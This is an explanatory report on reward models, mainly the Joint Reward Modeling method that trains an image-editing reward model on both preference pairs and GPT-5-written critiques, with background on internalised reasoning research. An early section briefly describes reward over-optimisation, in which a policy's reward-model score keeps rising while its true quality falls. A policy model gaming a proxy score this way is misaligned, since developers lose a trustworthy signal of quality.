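# Joint training of reward models on text generation and preference prediction

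## What reward models do, and the choice between scoring and writing

A reward model is a neural network that scores another model's output, such as a chat reply, a solution to a mathematics problem or an edited photograph. The score estimates how well people would like the output, and developers use such scores to steer the other model towards what people prefer. An ordinary reward model learns only to predict preferences, whereas a jointly trained one also learns to generate text, often a written evaluation of the output it scores.

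Some tasks need a learned score because they are hard to specify. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a tasteful edit, but most people can choose between two candidates. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on those choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks the method into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. The preferences can also come from automated judges, which are cheaper than people. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) counts strong language models among the common substitutes for human annotators.

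### What the score is for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the program keeps the highest-scoring answer.

Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the model that writes the answers, which is called the policy. The policy writes a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights to make answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. The usual objective also subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. The process repeats, often for thousands of batches. Each batch contains new answers, so nobody can compute the scores in advance, and a slow reward model slows the whole run.

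In both uses the score is a proxy for quality, and optimising it too hard eventually leads to over-optimisation, where a policy's reward-model score keeps rising while its true quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by using a large reward model in place of human judges and training smaller ones on its choices. As they optimised against a small model's score, the large model's score first rose and then fell. More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise it by a factor of only about 1.4.

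### From a preference pair to a loss

Reward models are trained mostly on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, an output that an annotator chose and one that the annotator rejected. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks for the names of two animal species that live in the ocean. Assistant A answers "Dolphin and shark." Assistant B answers that common ocean animals include sharks, whales and dolphins. If an annotator picks A, the standard record includes that choice but not the reason for it.

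To learn from this record, the reward model scores each answer separately, and a formula turns the two scores into a probability. The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If $r_c$ is the score of the chosen answer and $r_r$ the score of the rejected one, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the chosen answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}}.$$

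The ranking loss for the pair is $-\log P$, where $\log$ is the natural logarithm. If the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4, the difference of 0.8 makes $P$ about 0.69 and the loss about 0.37. If the scores were reversed, $P$ would be about 0.31 and the loss about 1.17. Equal scores give $P = 0.5$ and a loss of about 0.69.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4. A single score therefore has meaning only in comparison with other scores from the same model. Training on the pair pushes A's score up and B's score down, and the size of the correction is $1 - P$, here 0.31. If the network already ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, the correction is close to zero.

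### Backbone, heads and forward passes

Most current reward models start life as language models. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of numbers. The vectors then pass through a fixed number of layers. In each layer the vector at one position draws in information from the positions before it. The term for the vector at a given position and layer is hidden state, and the stack of layers that produces the hidden states is the backbone. One run of the input through all the layers is a forward pass. (Models that also handle images turn patches of the picture into vectors and treat them in much the same way.)

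A head is a small output layer on top of the backbone. The language head converts the hidden state at a position into a probability for every possible next token, while a reward head converts a hidden state into a score. In the common arrangement, which Lambert describes, the reward head is a linear layer that takes the hidden state of the last token and returns a single number. The last token's hidden state is the only one that can draw on the prompt and the whole answer. If hidden states have 4,096 numbers, this head has 4,097 adjustable weights, while the backbone has billions. The head can do little more than take a weighted sum. So for the score to reflect that the user asked for two animals and got three, the backbone must already have detected the mismatch and encoded it in the last hidden state in a form that a weighted sum can pick up.

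The language head has its own training penalty, the next-token cross-entropy, or generation loss. For a target text $y$ that follows an input $x$, it is

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

the sum, over all positions, of the negative log-probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Where the model gave the right token a probability of 0.9, the position adds 0.11 to the loss; at 0.25 it adds 1.39. A target text of 200 tokens thus yields 200 separate corrections, whereas a preference pair yields one. (The count flatters text somewhat, since plenty of those tokens are words like "the".)

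Training on a text is also much faster than generating one. During training, the full target text is already available, so a single forward pass gives the predictions at every position. During generation, each token depends on the ones before it, so a text of 200 tokens takes about 200 forward passes, run one after another. Each pass takes fairly little compute because the program stores earlier results and processes only the newest token.

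### Scoring without writing

A scalar reward model outputs its score directly. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes the usual method, which replaces a language model's language head with a linear reward head. A ranking loss then trains the network on preference pairs. This approach is appealing largely because it is direct. Each pair is labelled with the preferred output, the loss penalises the model for ranking the pair wrongly, and best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning can use the resulting score as it is. Scoring an answer takes one forward pass.

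The weakness is that each comparison conveys little information. In the ocean example, the network can lower its loss by learning to check the number of animals against the request, but it can do so just as well by learning that short answers win or that answers starting with "Common" lose. Other pairs will contradict some of these shortcuts, but those that agree with most of the data survive. Length is a familiar example, since annotators often favour longer answers. *Joint Reward Modeling* (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in image editing, where a scalar model may rely on local visual patterns when the instruction concerns how several regions of the picture fit together.

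Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, also object that a bare number doesn't show developers which criterion drove it, and that the design leaves the language model's ability to write unused. Their most consequential objection is that fitting the backbone to a reward head can distort the hidden states it learned by predicting text, which hurts the model on inputs unlike its training data. A comparison in *GRAM* (2025), which proposes a general-purpose generative reward model, is consistent with this. The scalar model did better on test data that resembled its training data, while the generative model did better on data that did not.

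### Writing before scoring

A generative reward model keeps the language head and gives its verdict as text. In the common pairwise form, the model receives instructions, the user's prompt and both answers, and outputs a letter for the better one. Mahan and colleagues train one version that outputs the letter immediately and another that first writes a chain of thought (its reasoning steps). Here the chain of thought is a critique, meaning a written assessment of what is right or wrong with the answers.

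For the ocean question, one of the trained models wrote a critique that first criticized A for its lack of detail, then noted that the user had asked for two species and B had named three, and chose A. Unlike a bare comparison, a critique can put the deciding fact in the text, where later tokens can build on it. Writing a critique does not guarantee that it will include the right fact, however. The same language model without the extra training also wrote an analysis of the pair, which described B's list as more comprehensive.

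Reinforcement learning needs a numerical score, but a reward model that writes its verdict produces a letter. The standard workaround is to use the model's confidence in its verdict. *Reward Auditor* (2025), which tests reward models under realistic disturbances, defines the score as the log-probability of the verdict letter after the explanation. Mahan and colleagues show how such a probability connects to the Bradley–Terry formula. If the model assigns probability $p$ to an answer beating a fixed reference answer, then $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the difference between their scores. For $p = 0.69$, the difference is 0.8, the same as in the earlier example.

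Training a model to write critiques requires example critiques, which ordinary preference data don't contain. Mahan and colleagues try two ways of getting them. In one, a model sees the correct verdict and writes a justification for it. In the other, the model being trained writes its own reasoning, and the researchers keep the attempts that end in the correct verdict. A model writes the critiques in both cases, and a correct verdict is only weak evidence that the reasoning is sound.

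The other difficulty is that generative models need more computation. A scalar model scores an answer in one forward pass over it, whereas a generative model that writes a 200-token critique needs about 200 more passes for each judgement in a reinforcement-learning run.

It is also not settled that the extra work produces a better training signal. Lambert judges that generative models tend to score lower than existing reward models on the benchmarks built for comparing them. *RRC* (2026), which proposes a way of turning rankings into rewards, ran a more controlled test by training both kinds of model from the same 3-billion-parameter language model on the same preference data. The generative model ranked answers much better, but using its scores in reinforcement learning brought only marginal gains. The paper's explanation is that the model had been trained to pick the right verdict token,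 and that the probability of that token is a poor measure of how good an answer is.

### Using the text only in training

Most of the computation a critique requires goes into writing it. A network can learn from all the tokens of an existing critique in one forward pass, so a reward model could train on critiques and still score quickly. In this arrangement, a reward head and a language head share one backbone. During training, the ranking loss is applied to the reward head and the generation loss to the language head, with critiques as the target text, so both losses shape the same hidden states. At scoring time, the language head is unused, and the reward head produces the score after a single pass. Wu's survey already has a category for reward models with two such heads, but those output a critique together with the score. Joint Reward Modeling (JRM), the image-editing method of Yang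 and colleagues, drops the critique when it scores. They motivate this by analogy with human experts, who begin by analysing cases explicitly and in time come to judge them at a glance. Whether a network does anything comparable, and whether training on critiques improves scores when no critique is written, are empirical questions. Practice at writing critiques might lead the backbone to work out, within one pass, the facts on which a critique would have depended. It might also help for a simpler reason, for instance because continued training on text protects the hidden states from the distortion that Pan and colleagues describe.

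## How joint training works, step by step

JRM's training data begin with human judgements of edited photographs. In *EditReward*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe more than 200,000 preference pairs annotated by trained experts, and fit a scalar reward model to them. In each pair, the prompt is a photograph with an editing instruction, and the outputs are two edited versions of the photograph. To add written reasons, Yang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 model write critiques for 200,000 samples.

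### Critiques that justify a score

GPT-5 worked from two standard prompts. The one for instruction following contains the instruction, the original image, one edited image and the sample's existing score out of 4. GPT-5 first listed every region involved in the edit, giving each a short label and bounding-box coordinates. It then justified the score region by region, with a numbered tag before its remarks on each region and a global tag before its remarks on whatever should have stayed the same. In the prompt's example, the instruction is to change a cat into a dog and make the grass blue, with the dog as region 0 and the grass as region 1.

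The request about visual quality contains only the edited image and its score, and the critique must not mention the instruction. The critiques can therefore describe a distorted face or inconsistent shadows, but not light that no longer matches the original photograph.

Both requests also specify what a critique for each score should contain. For visual quality, a 4 calls for perfect lighting and no artefacts, a 2 for obvious flaws such as blurred edges, and a 3 for general praise and one specific minor flaw. If an annotator gave a 3 to an edit with no visible flaw, GPT-5 would still have to find or invent one. Some of the training text may therefore be rationalisation, which the generation loss still trains the network to predict.

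Giving GPT-5 the score also adds information to the critiques that a model trained on rankings alone doesn't get. A preference pair records which edit won. A critique that justifies a 2 out of 4 also reveals roughly how good that edit was by itself, because it is worded differently from a critique that justifies a 3. To predict the opening words well, the network has to estimate the score before the critique mentions any facts. Part of any improvement could therefore come from these extra grades rather than from the analysis. Yang and colleagues tested this by training on critiques that GPT-5 wrote without seeing the score, and the resulting model came close to the full method. The grades are thus unlikely to explain most of the gain, although those critiques still contain GPT-5's own assessment of each edit.

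### One backbone, two heads

JRM's backbone comes from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Alibaba that has about 8 billion weights and accepts both images and text. Yang and colleagues append one extra token to the input. The paper doesn't name it, so this report calls it the "scoring token". It doesn't correspond to any word, and its input vector is learned during training along with everything else. Because the token comes after the images and the instruction, its hidden states can draw on all of them. The reward head computes the score from the token's final hidden state, $h$.

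An ordinary scalar reward model has no language head, so its score can be computed from the last token of the answer without interfering with next-word prediction. JRM keeps its language head during training, and using a separate token for the score means that the same position doesn't have to be used for both.

The reward head outputs two scores, one for instruction following and one for visual quality, which match the two kinds of critique. An edit that puts a convincing dog in the wrong place can score low on instruction following but high on visual quality. The language head predicts the text of the critiques.

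### The ranking loss

For ranking, Yang and colleagues borrow a refinement of the Bradley–Terry formula from HPSv3, a 2025 reward model for generated images. Annotators disagree with one another, and sometimes with themselves, so a network that commits to one exact score per output will take large penalties on pairs with an unreliable label. The refinement treats each score as a bell curve with a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$. The predicted probability that an annotator prefers the chosen edit is then the average of the Bradley–Terry probability over all the values that the two scores might take:

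$$P = \iint \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}}\; N(r_c \mid \mu_c, \sigma_c)\; N(r_r \mid \mu_r, \sigma_r)\; dr_c\, dr_r.$$

The ranking loss is still $-\log P$. With mean scores of 1.2 for the chosen edit and 0.4 for the rejected one, and spreads close to zero, the loss is 0.37, the same as under the ordinary formula. With a spread of 1 on each score, $P$ falls to about 0.64 and the loss rises to 0.44, so the wider spread slightly increases the loss on a pair that the network ranks correctly. If the annotator had preferred the other edit, the loss would be 1.17 with no spread but only 1.03 with a spread of 1. On these numbers, the wider spread gives a lower average loss once annotators disagree with the network's ranking on more than about a third of such pairs. Training therefore tends to widen the spread on edits whose labels are hard to predict, and noisy pairs change the means less.

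### Putting the two losses together

The generation loss takes the critique as its target text, and the total loss is

$$L_{\text{total}} = (1 - \alpha)\, L_{\text{rank}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{LM}},$$

where $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the generation loss and $\alpha$, the language weight, is 0.7 in the final model.

The cat and the grass can serve as a worked example, with invented numbers. Edit A turns the cat into a dog and the grass blue. Edit B also produces a dog but leaves the grass green, and the annotator chooses A. The network gives A a mean score of 1.2 and B a mean score of 0.4 with very little spread, so the ranking loss is 0.37. The network also predicts a critique of B, whose remarks on region 1 say that the grass is still green. If the generation loss averages 1.5 per token, the total is

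$$0.3 \times 0.37 + 0.7 \times 1.5 \approx 0.11 + 1.05 = 1.16.$$

This calculation assumes that the generation loss is averaged over tokens, but the paper's formula sums over them. For a 100-token critique, the sum would be 150 and the total loss would be about 105.1, including 0.11 from the ranking loss.

Training responds to how a loss changes when the model's weights change, rather than to the size of the loss itself, but the same factor of 100 applies. With averaging, an $\alpha$ of 0.7 makes the text count 2.3 times as much as the ranking. With summing over 100 tokens, the text counts 233 times as much, and $\alpha$ would have to be about 0.023 to give the same balance as averaging does at 0.7. Summing would also make long critiques count for more than short ones. Yang and colleagues use the AdamW optimiser, which largely cancels the overall scale of a loss by dividing each weight's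 correction by the typical size of its recent corrections, but this doesn't change the proportion between the two losses.

The paper doesn't state how it normalises the generation loss. It probably averages the loss, since Hugging Face's Transformers, the library used in the experiments, does so by default, and papers often leave that division out of the formula. Yang and colleagues plan to release their code, which would show how the loss is normalised. Until then, an $\alpha$ of 0.7 can't be read as "70 per cent text". Comparing values of $\alpha$ within their experiments is safer, because every run presumably handles the text in the same way. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 0.7 multiplies the weight of the text loss relative to the ranking loss by about 5.4, whether or not the text loss is averaged.

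### What training costs

Most of the remaining settings are ordinary for adapting a model of this size. The peak learning rate is $2 \times 10^{-6}$, low enough that no single update moves the backbone far from the original Qwen model. Adding text makes the early corrections larger, especially at higher values of $\alpha$, but Yang and colleagues report that they settle within the first epoch (one full pass through the training data).

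They report that training took 40 to 50 GPU-hours on 8 GPUs, which would be five or six hours of running time. That is hard to reconcile with their loss curves, which extend to 5.5 epochs. If an epoch covers all 200,000 pairs, the run processed 1.1 million pairs, or at least six per second on each GPU. That would be remarkably fast for a model with 8 billion weights, since every pair involves a photograph, two edits and a critique. Perhaps the figure means 40 to 50 hours on the whole machine, or 320 to 400 GPU-hours. Either amount is small by the standards of the field. Neither includes the cost of having GPT-5 write the critiques, which has to be paid once for each new set of training data.

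Scoring takes one forward pass over the photograph, the edited image, the instruction and the scoring token. A developer can also switch on the language head to get a written critique of an edit, but this doesn't change the score.

### From the critique to the score

Qwen's language model is a causal transformer, so the scoring token can't attend to anything placed after it, and the input contains no critique at scoring time. The critiques can therefore affect the score only by having changed the network's weights during training.

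It gets there through gradients. After each batch of examples, the training program calculates, for every weight in the network, how much the total loss would change if that weight changed slightly. This quantity is the gradient, and the optimiser uses it to decide which way to move each weight and how far. The weights of the reward head affect only the ranking loss, so only preferences train them. The weights of the language head affect only the generation loss, so only text trains them. The backbone's weights affect both losses, and their gradient is a mixture:

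$$\nabla L_{\text{total}} = (1 - \alpha)\, \nabla L_{\text{rank}} + \alpha\, \nabla L_{\text{LM}}.$$

After thousands of these updates, the backbone differs from one trained on preferences alone. It computes a different $h$ for the same edit, so the reward head returns a different score.

In the example, the critique of edit B contains the words "the grass is still green". The network can lower its loss on "green" by giving the word a higher probability, but to do so across many different pictures it has to use the grass's actual colour. Predicting "still" is harder because it also requires detecting that the instruction asked for a different colour. Gradients from these two tokens strengthen the weights that carry colour information from the grass patches and those that compare it with the instruction. Box coordinates have a similar effect when the target text includes them, since grammar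 doesn't help predict where the grass begins. Many other tokens, such as punctuation and stock phrases, provide no training signal about this edit.

The model uses the same weights at every position, including the scoring token. If it also compares the requested colour with the actual colour at that token, $h$ will contain some information about the mismatch, and the ranking loss can train the reward head to lower the score for it. The preference pair alone would also push the network to detect the mismatch, but less specifically, because A might have won for its sharper dog, whereas the critique explicitly mentions the grass.

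This account requires the mismatch to be represented at the scoring token and the reward head to use it. A low generation loss guarantees neither, and the first condition is the more doubtful. When the network predicts "still green", it has just read the tag for region 1 and the words "the grass is", which indicate one region and one property to check. At the scoring token, the network has no such cue and has to gather the state of the dog, the grass and the background all at once, in a fixed number of layers. It could become very good at writing that the grass is still green while checking the grass only when the text reaches that point, which would do little to improve the representation at the scoring token.

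### Where the critique stands

The order of the training sequence determines how directly the text can affect the scoring token. If the images and instruction come first, then the scoring token, then the critique, the critique's tokens can attend to the scoring token's hidden states from every layer but the last. (Attention in each layer uses the output of the layer below, so only an output head uses the final layer's output.) The generation loss therefore sends gradients back through the scoring token, which can train it to store information that helps predict the critique. This may not happen, because the critique's tokens can also attend directly to the images and instruction. Blocking that direct attention would force everything the critique needs to pass through the scoring token.

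If the critique came before the scoring token, the token could attend to it. For a model that must later score without a critique, this would badly degrade its scores. GPT-5 wrote each critique to fit a known score, so a critique that describes complete failure reveals that the score is low. During training, the reward head could rank the pair from the critique and mostly ignore the images. At scoring time the critique would be missing, and the head would receive hidden states unlike those it was trained on. Putting the critique first works only if the reward model also writes a critique before every score.

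The critique and the scoring token can also sit in separate sequences. The network then processes an edit once to score it and again to predict the critique, and the program adds the two losses. No gradient from the text loss passes through the scoring token, so the text can influence the score only by changing the weights that both runs share. This is the least direct of the possible routes, but the influence can still be large because both runs extract information from the same images and instruction, and weights that do this better help both.

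The paper doesn't specify where JRM places the critique relative to the scoring token, but its formulas narrow the options. In them, $h$ depends only on the image and the instruction, so the scoring token can't attend to the critique. The probability of the critique is also a function of $h$, which would fit a critique that follows the scoring token. But this may only be loose notation, since a transformer's language head uses a different hidden state at each position. The prompts for generating text hint at separate sequences, because each covers either instruction following or visual quality, whereas the scoring token yields both scores together. The code would also show which arrangement JRM uses.

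The answer affects how to interpret JRM's results. If the critique follows the scoring token, the generation loss can train that token to summarise an evaluation before the network has written any of it, which is fairly close to absorbing a critique. If the sequences are separate, a gain in accuracy would be easier to attribute to better general perception of images and instructions.

### Other texts to train on

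Several earlier reward models also combine a ranking or correctness loss with a generation loss, but they differ in the kind of text they learn to generate. In some, the target text is the output being judged. The Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), a 2024 method for chat responses, adds a generation loss on good responses. In 2021, OpenAI researchers trained verifiers to check answers to school mathematics problems and, at the same time, to generate solutions. In both cases the score comes after the text, but scoring takes little compute because the policy has already written the response or solution and the reward model only has to process it.

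When the generation loss is applied to responses, the training text contains no written evaluations. A good response to the request for two ocean species shows what an answer should look like but doesn't explain why a list of three is worse. A mathematics solution does spell out reasoning, but that reasoning leads to an answer rather than a judgment of someone else's answer. So if this loss improves a reward model's scores, the improvement can't come from learning from critiques. A more natural explanation is that the loss helps preserve what the backbone already knew about language, which could also partly explain improvements when the text is a critique.

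When a reward model writes critiques, the order of text and score determines how much computation each judgement takes. Critique-out-loud reward models, which appeared in 2024, write a critique and then compute the score from a reward head at the end of it. The score can depend on anything in the critique, including intermediate conclusions that the network couldn't have reached in a single forward pass, but every judgement requires generating a full critique. JRM's reward head uses only what the backbone has computed by the end of one forward pass, so the method assumes that this already includes most of what a critique would have contributed.

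### A more modest claim

Yang and colleagues have changed their description of what that forward pass contains. The first version of their paper, posted on 7 February 2026, had the subtitle *Internalizing Chain-of-Thought for Efficient Visual Reward Models*. They claimed in the abstract that joint training internalises the semantic and reasoning abilities of generative models. They called the result "Latent Chain-of-Thought" and concluded that the backbone implicitly learns high-level logical reasoning and needs no written steps when it scores.

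The later version has the subtitle *Teaching Reward Models to Judge Like Experts* and drops the term. Yang and colleagues instead describe semantic analysis that the model learns in training and then turns into efficient judgements. The method is the same, $\alpha$ is still 0.7, and the reported gains from using JRM in reinforcement learning haven't changed. The new material includes experiments that vary the training text. Yang and colleagues conclude from these that the gains come mainly from evaluations specific to each sample.

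The two descriptions need different evidence. A latent chain of thought would be a process inside the network in which one intermediate result feeds the next. For edit B, some layer would have to locate the grass and encode its colour, a later layer would have to compare that colour with the requested blue, and the score would have to depend on the comparison. To establish this, researchers would have to find the intermediate results and show that disturbing them changes the score. The later claim is weaker because it requires only that the hidden states contain more of the facts that matter for judging an edit. It would hold even if the critiques had only taught the network to represent grass more clearly.

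The later version is only a partial retreat. It keeps the analogy with human experts and still says that joint training helps the backbone capture "implicit logical constraints". Whether an edit satisfies such a constraint depends on how several facts relate to each other, so how much a network can work out in one pass remains an open question under either title.

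## What a network can work out without writing the steps

JRM computes its score in a single forward pass, so it must apply anything it learned from the critiques within a fixed number of layers. Most research on how much a network can compute this way uses arithmetic and school mathematics, though one set of experiments also tests judging chat answers.

### Three meanings of internalised reasoning

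Suppose training on critiques makes JRM better at marking down edit B, which turned the cat into a dog but left the grass green. "Internalised reasoning" could refer to at least three causes of that improvement.

The network may have learned *better features*, meaning hidden states that represent the relevant facts, such as the colour of the grass, more clearly. If so, it should also improve on new photographs and instructions where the verdict depends on the same kinds of facts, and on easy cases as well as hard ones. It should improve less on problems that need a longer chain of steps, because it must still combine the facts.

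The network may instead have learned a *shortcut* from input to verdict. After thousands of instructions that ask for one object to change and another to take a new colour, it could map the general look of such a case straight to a score. Shortcuts can be very accurate on familiar material, so the gains should be largest on cases that resemble the training data and smaller on unusual combinations. The network should fail on problems longer than any in training, even if every step is familiar.

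The strongest meaning is *hidden computation*, in which one layer's intermediate result feeds a later layer. A network that does this should handle new combinations of familiar steps. It should stay accurate on longer problems until they require more steps than its layers can perform, so a deeper network should handle longer problems. Yang and colleagues' original term, "Latent Chain-of-Thought", implies hidden computation, while their later wording implies only better features.

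The boundaries between the three meanings are blurred. Comparing the colour of the grass with the colour in the instruction is already a small computation, and one network could use shortcuts on some inputs and compute on others. Still, a higher score on test data that resemble the training data is compatible with all three. Longer problems and unfamiliar combinations separate them better.

### How many steps fit into one pass

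Each layer of a transformer works from the output of the layer below and processes all input positions in parallel. A longer input therefore adds parallel work but doesn't lengthen the chain of dependent operations. A 24-layer model has 24 layers in which to build one result on another, whether the input has 50 tokens or 5,000.

Writing out steps lengthens the chain of computation behind an answer, because each token the model produces goes back in at the bottom layer and all the layers can process it again. If a 24-layer model writes $T$ tokens before its answer, the longest chain passes through about $24 \times (T + 1)$ layers. With 75 tokens of working, that is 1,824 layers.

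Merrill and Sabharwal proved a formal version of this intuition. They showed that a threshold circuit of fixed depth can reproduce whatever a transformer computes in one pass, provided the transformer has a fixed number of layers and the precision of its arithmetic grows only very slowly with the length of the input. A threshold circuit is a network of simple gates that each check whether enough of their inputs are on. Li and colleagues (2024) proved that a fixed-depth transformer can reproduce much deeper circuits if it writes a long enough chain of thought, using roughly one token per gate.

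Checking the grass in edit B takes only a few dependent steps, so it fits easily within one pass. If the instruction asks for ten changes instead of two, the network can check all ten in parallel and add up the failures, which takes more computation but no more dependent steps.

Some judgements take more steps as the instruction gets longer. Suppose a photograph shows five coloured cups in a row, and the instruction lists swaps to make in order, starting with the cups in positions 2 and 4, then those in positions 1 and 2. To judge whether an edit shows the right final arrangement, the model has to account for every swap, and the effect of each one depends on the swaps before it. A critique could record the arrangement after every swap. Complexity theorists generally believe that without such a record, no network of fixed depth can handle lists of every length, though nobody has proved it.

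The theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit. On a list of fixed length, a network could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Sixteen swaps would take four rounds and a thousand would take ten. Models of about 8 billion weights, the size of JRM's backbone, usually have between thirty and forty layers, so the theorem doesn't prevent one from handling any list a user is likely to type. It also doesn't show whether training would find such a procedure, which is probably the more important question.

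Typical preference judgements require less depth. Most editing instructions involve a few changes that the model can check independently, and one obvious fault often decides the annotator's choice. Solutions to mathematics problems normally include their working, so a reward model can check all the lines at once to see whether each follows from the ones before. This takes less depth than solving the problem from scratch, but it doesn't work if the solution leaves steps out. The model's answers don't need to be exact either, since ranking a few more pairs correctly already lowers the ranking loss. So one pass can't replace every possible critique, but it may well be able to replace those that GPT-5 writes about photographs.

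### Multiplication without the working

Long multiplication is useful for studying hidden computation because the steps are easy to write out and the answer is easy to check. Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) tried to move those steps into a network's layers in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, which Yang and colleagues cite. They used a teacher model that writes out the partial products before the answer, and whose hidden states encode this working as vectors. They took one vector from each layer, using later points in the working for higher layers, and trained a student model to answer from these vectors without the written steps. They then trained another network, the emulator, to predict the vectors from the problem alone. Finally, they joined the emulator to the student and trained the pair on correct answers.

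GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, reached 96% accuracy on products of two five-digit numbers without writing the steps, compared with 2% when trained only on answers and 100% when writing the steps. The 12-layer GPT-2 Small reached 97% on four-digit numbers but only 10% on five-digit ones, for which it seems to have had too few layers. More layers alone did not help, since the 36-layer GPT-2 Large got 1% of the five-digit problems right when trained only on answers.

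A simpler method soon showed that twelve layers had been enough. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) started with a model that writes out all its working. In each epoch of training, they deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working, until the model had to answer straight away. GPT-2 Small then solved 95% of five-digit problems and 99% of nine-digit ones, for which the written working takes 246 tokens. The researchers point out that the emulator had to fit its working into the hidden states at the last input position. Gradual removal lets the network spread the work over all the input positions.

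This is the best evidence that a written procedure can turn into hidden computation. There are about $8 \times 10^{17}$ pairs of nine-digit numbers, and the training set contained 808,000, so the network can't have memorised its answers and must have learned some way of multiplying. That method needn't resemble the written one, and the 246 tokens of working aren't 246 steps that each depend on the last. Most of the partial products can be worked out independently, and circuits of fixed depth can multiply numbers of any length. Multiplication, unlike the cups task, therefore suits a parallel machine even though it is long.

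The experiments also trained and tested each model on numbers of the same length, so they don't show whether a nine-digit model could manage ten digits. That test would be the most informative about longer problems. On eleven-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small's accuracy fell to zero when it wrote no steps, but stayed above 70% when it wrote some of them and ran four times as fast as with the full written method.

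Training was fragile too. Removing sixteen tokens per epoch instead of eight made training fail on seven-digit numbers, and so did removing the working from the end instead of the beginning. In one pair of nine-digit runs that differed only in their random seed, just one model learned to multiply without writing out the working.

These difficulties matter for JRM because its training has no comparable stage. Gradual removal repeatedly takes away some of the text the model has been relying on and penalises the model if its answer gets worse. JRM's network learns to write complete critiques throughout training, and nothing in the loss requires it to do the same reasoning internally when it computes the score.

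### School mathematics is harder to absorb

Word problems combine reading with arithmetic and come in less regular forms. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of word problems that take two to eight steps, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. When they trained a 6-billion-weight GPT-3 model to give the final answer without writing the steps, its solve rate fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. The result is dated, but it shows how heavily an early language model depended on its written working.

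Later attempts to do without written steps had mixed success. The most direct was *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2024). In the title, "System 1" means a model that answers immediately, and "System 2" means any method that generates intermediate text first. Yu, Xu and colleagues had Llama-2-70B-chat reason in writing, kept its majority answer from ten attempts, discarded the reasoning and trained the same model to give the answer alone. The table compares their GSM8K result with those of the two multiplication papers, as percentages of problems solved.

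| Model | Method | No steps | Internalised | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | Emulator | 17 | 22 | 44 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Gradual removal | 17 | 35 | 44 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | Gradual removal | 28 | 31 | 74 |
| Mistral 7B | Gradual removal | 38 | 51 | 68 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | Final answers only | 8 | 7 | 53 |

The Llama figures, both with and without written steps, come from prompting, while the other models were trained for each condition. Gradually removing the written steps closed about two-thirds of the gap between answering directly and writing the steps in GPT-2 Medium, and a little over 40% in Mistral. It closed only about 7% in Phi-3, the strongest of them when writing the steps, so being good at written reasoning evidently doesn't make a model good at answering without it.

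Llama-2-70B has 80 layers and the problems have at most eight steps, so it probably didn't fail for lack of depth. The training data are a more likely cause. Yu and colleagues had 7,461 questions, and only 57% of the answers they trained on were correct. The multiplication papers used a GSM8K training set of 378,000 problems, most of which GPT-4 wrote in the same format as the originals. With that much data, Mistral reached 38% without ever training on written steps.

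A model trained on a large set of similar problems may also learn shortcuts. If it has seen many variants of "A has some books, B has twice as many", it may recognise the type and apply a ready-made formula. A fair test would use problems that need more steps than those in training. The closest available test is GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes it in its comparisons. A Llama-3.2 model with a billion weights, trained by gradual removal of the written steps, solves 19.8% of the ordinary problems and 3.3% of the hard ones. With written steps, the same model drops from 54.1% to 15.7%. The internalised version therefore keeps about a sixth of its accuracy, while the written version keeps nearly 30%. For GPT-2, the two versions lose almost the same proportion. These results are weak evidence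 for shortcuts, also because larger numbers make the arithmetic harder without adding any steps.

In the emulator experiments, before the final round of training on GSM8K, the researchers could translate the emulator's predicted vectors back into words that looked much like the teacher's steps. The combined system then solved 9.4% of the validation problems. After the final round it solved 21.9%, but the translated vectors no longer made sense to a reader. When the researchers froze the emulator and trained only the student, accuracy reached 13.0%. The written steps gave the network a starting point, and it did better once it no longer had to reproduce them. If critiques work the same way, a reward model could benefit from them even if nothing inside it resembles a critique.

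All of these models are much weaker than the strongest systems of 2026. GPT-4, from 2023, solved 44% of GSM8K problems when it had to answer immediately and 91% when it could write out the steps, and later models may do far more in a single pass. The small models are still relevant to JRM because its backbone is about the size of Mistral 7B, though considerably newer.

### Judging without a written evaluation

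The same direct approach did succeed at comparing two chat answers, a task much closer to a reward model's job than multiplication is. Yu and colleagues started from Branch-Solve-Merge, in which a model lists criteria suited to the user's question, assesses the answers on each criterion in separate calls, and combines the results into a verdict. They ran it on 19,672 pairs of answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, showing each pair in both orders. They kept the pairs for which the winner stayed the same and trained Llama-2-70B-chat to output the verdict without writing the evaluation.

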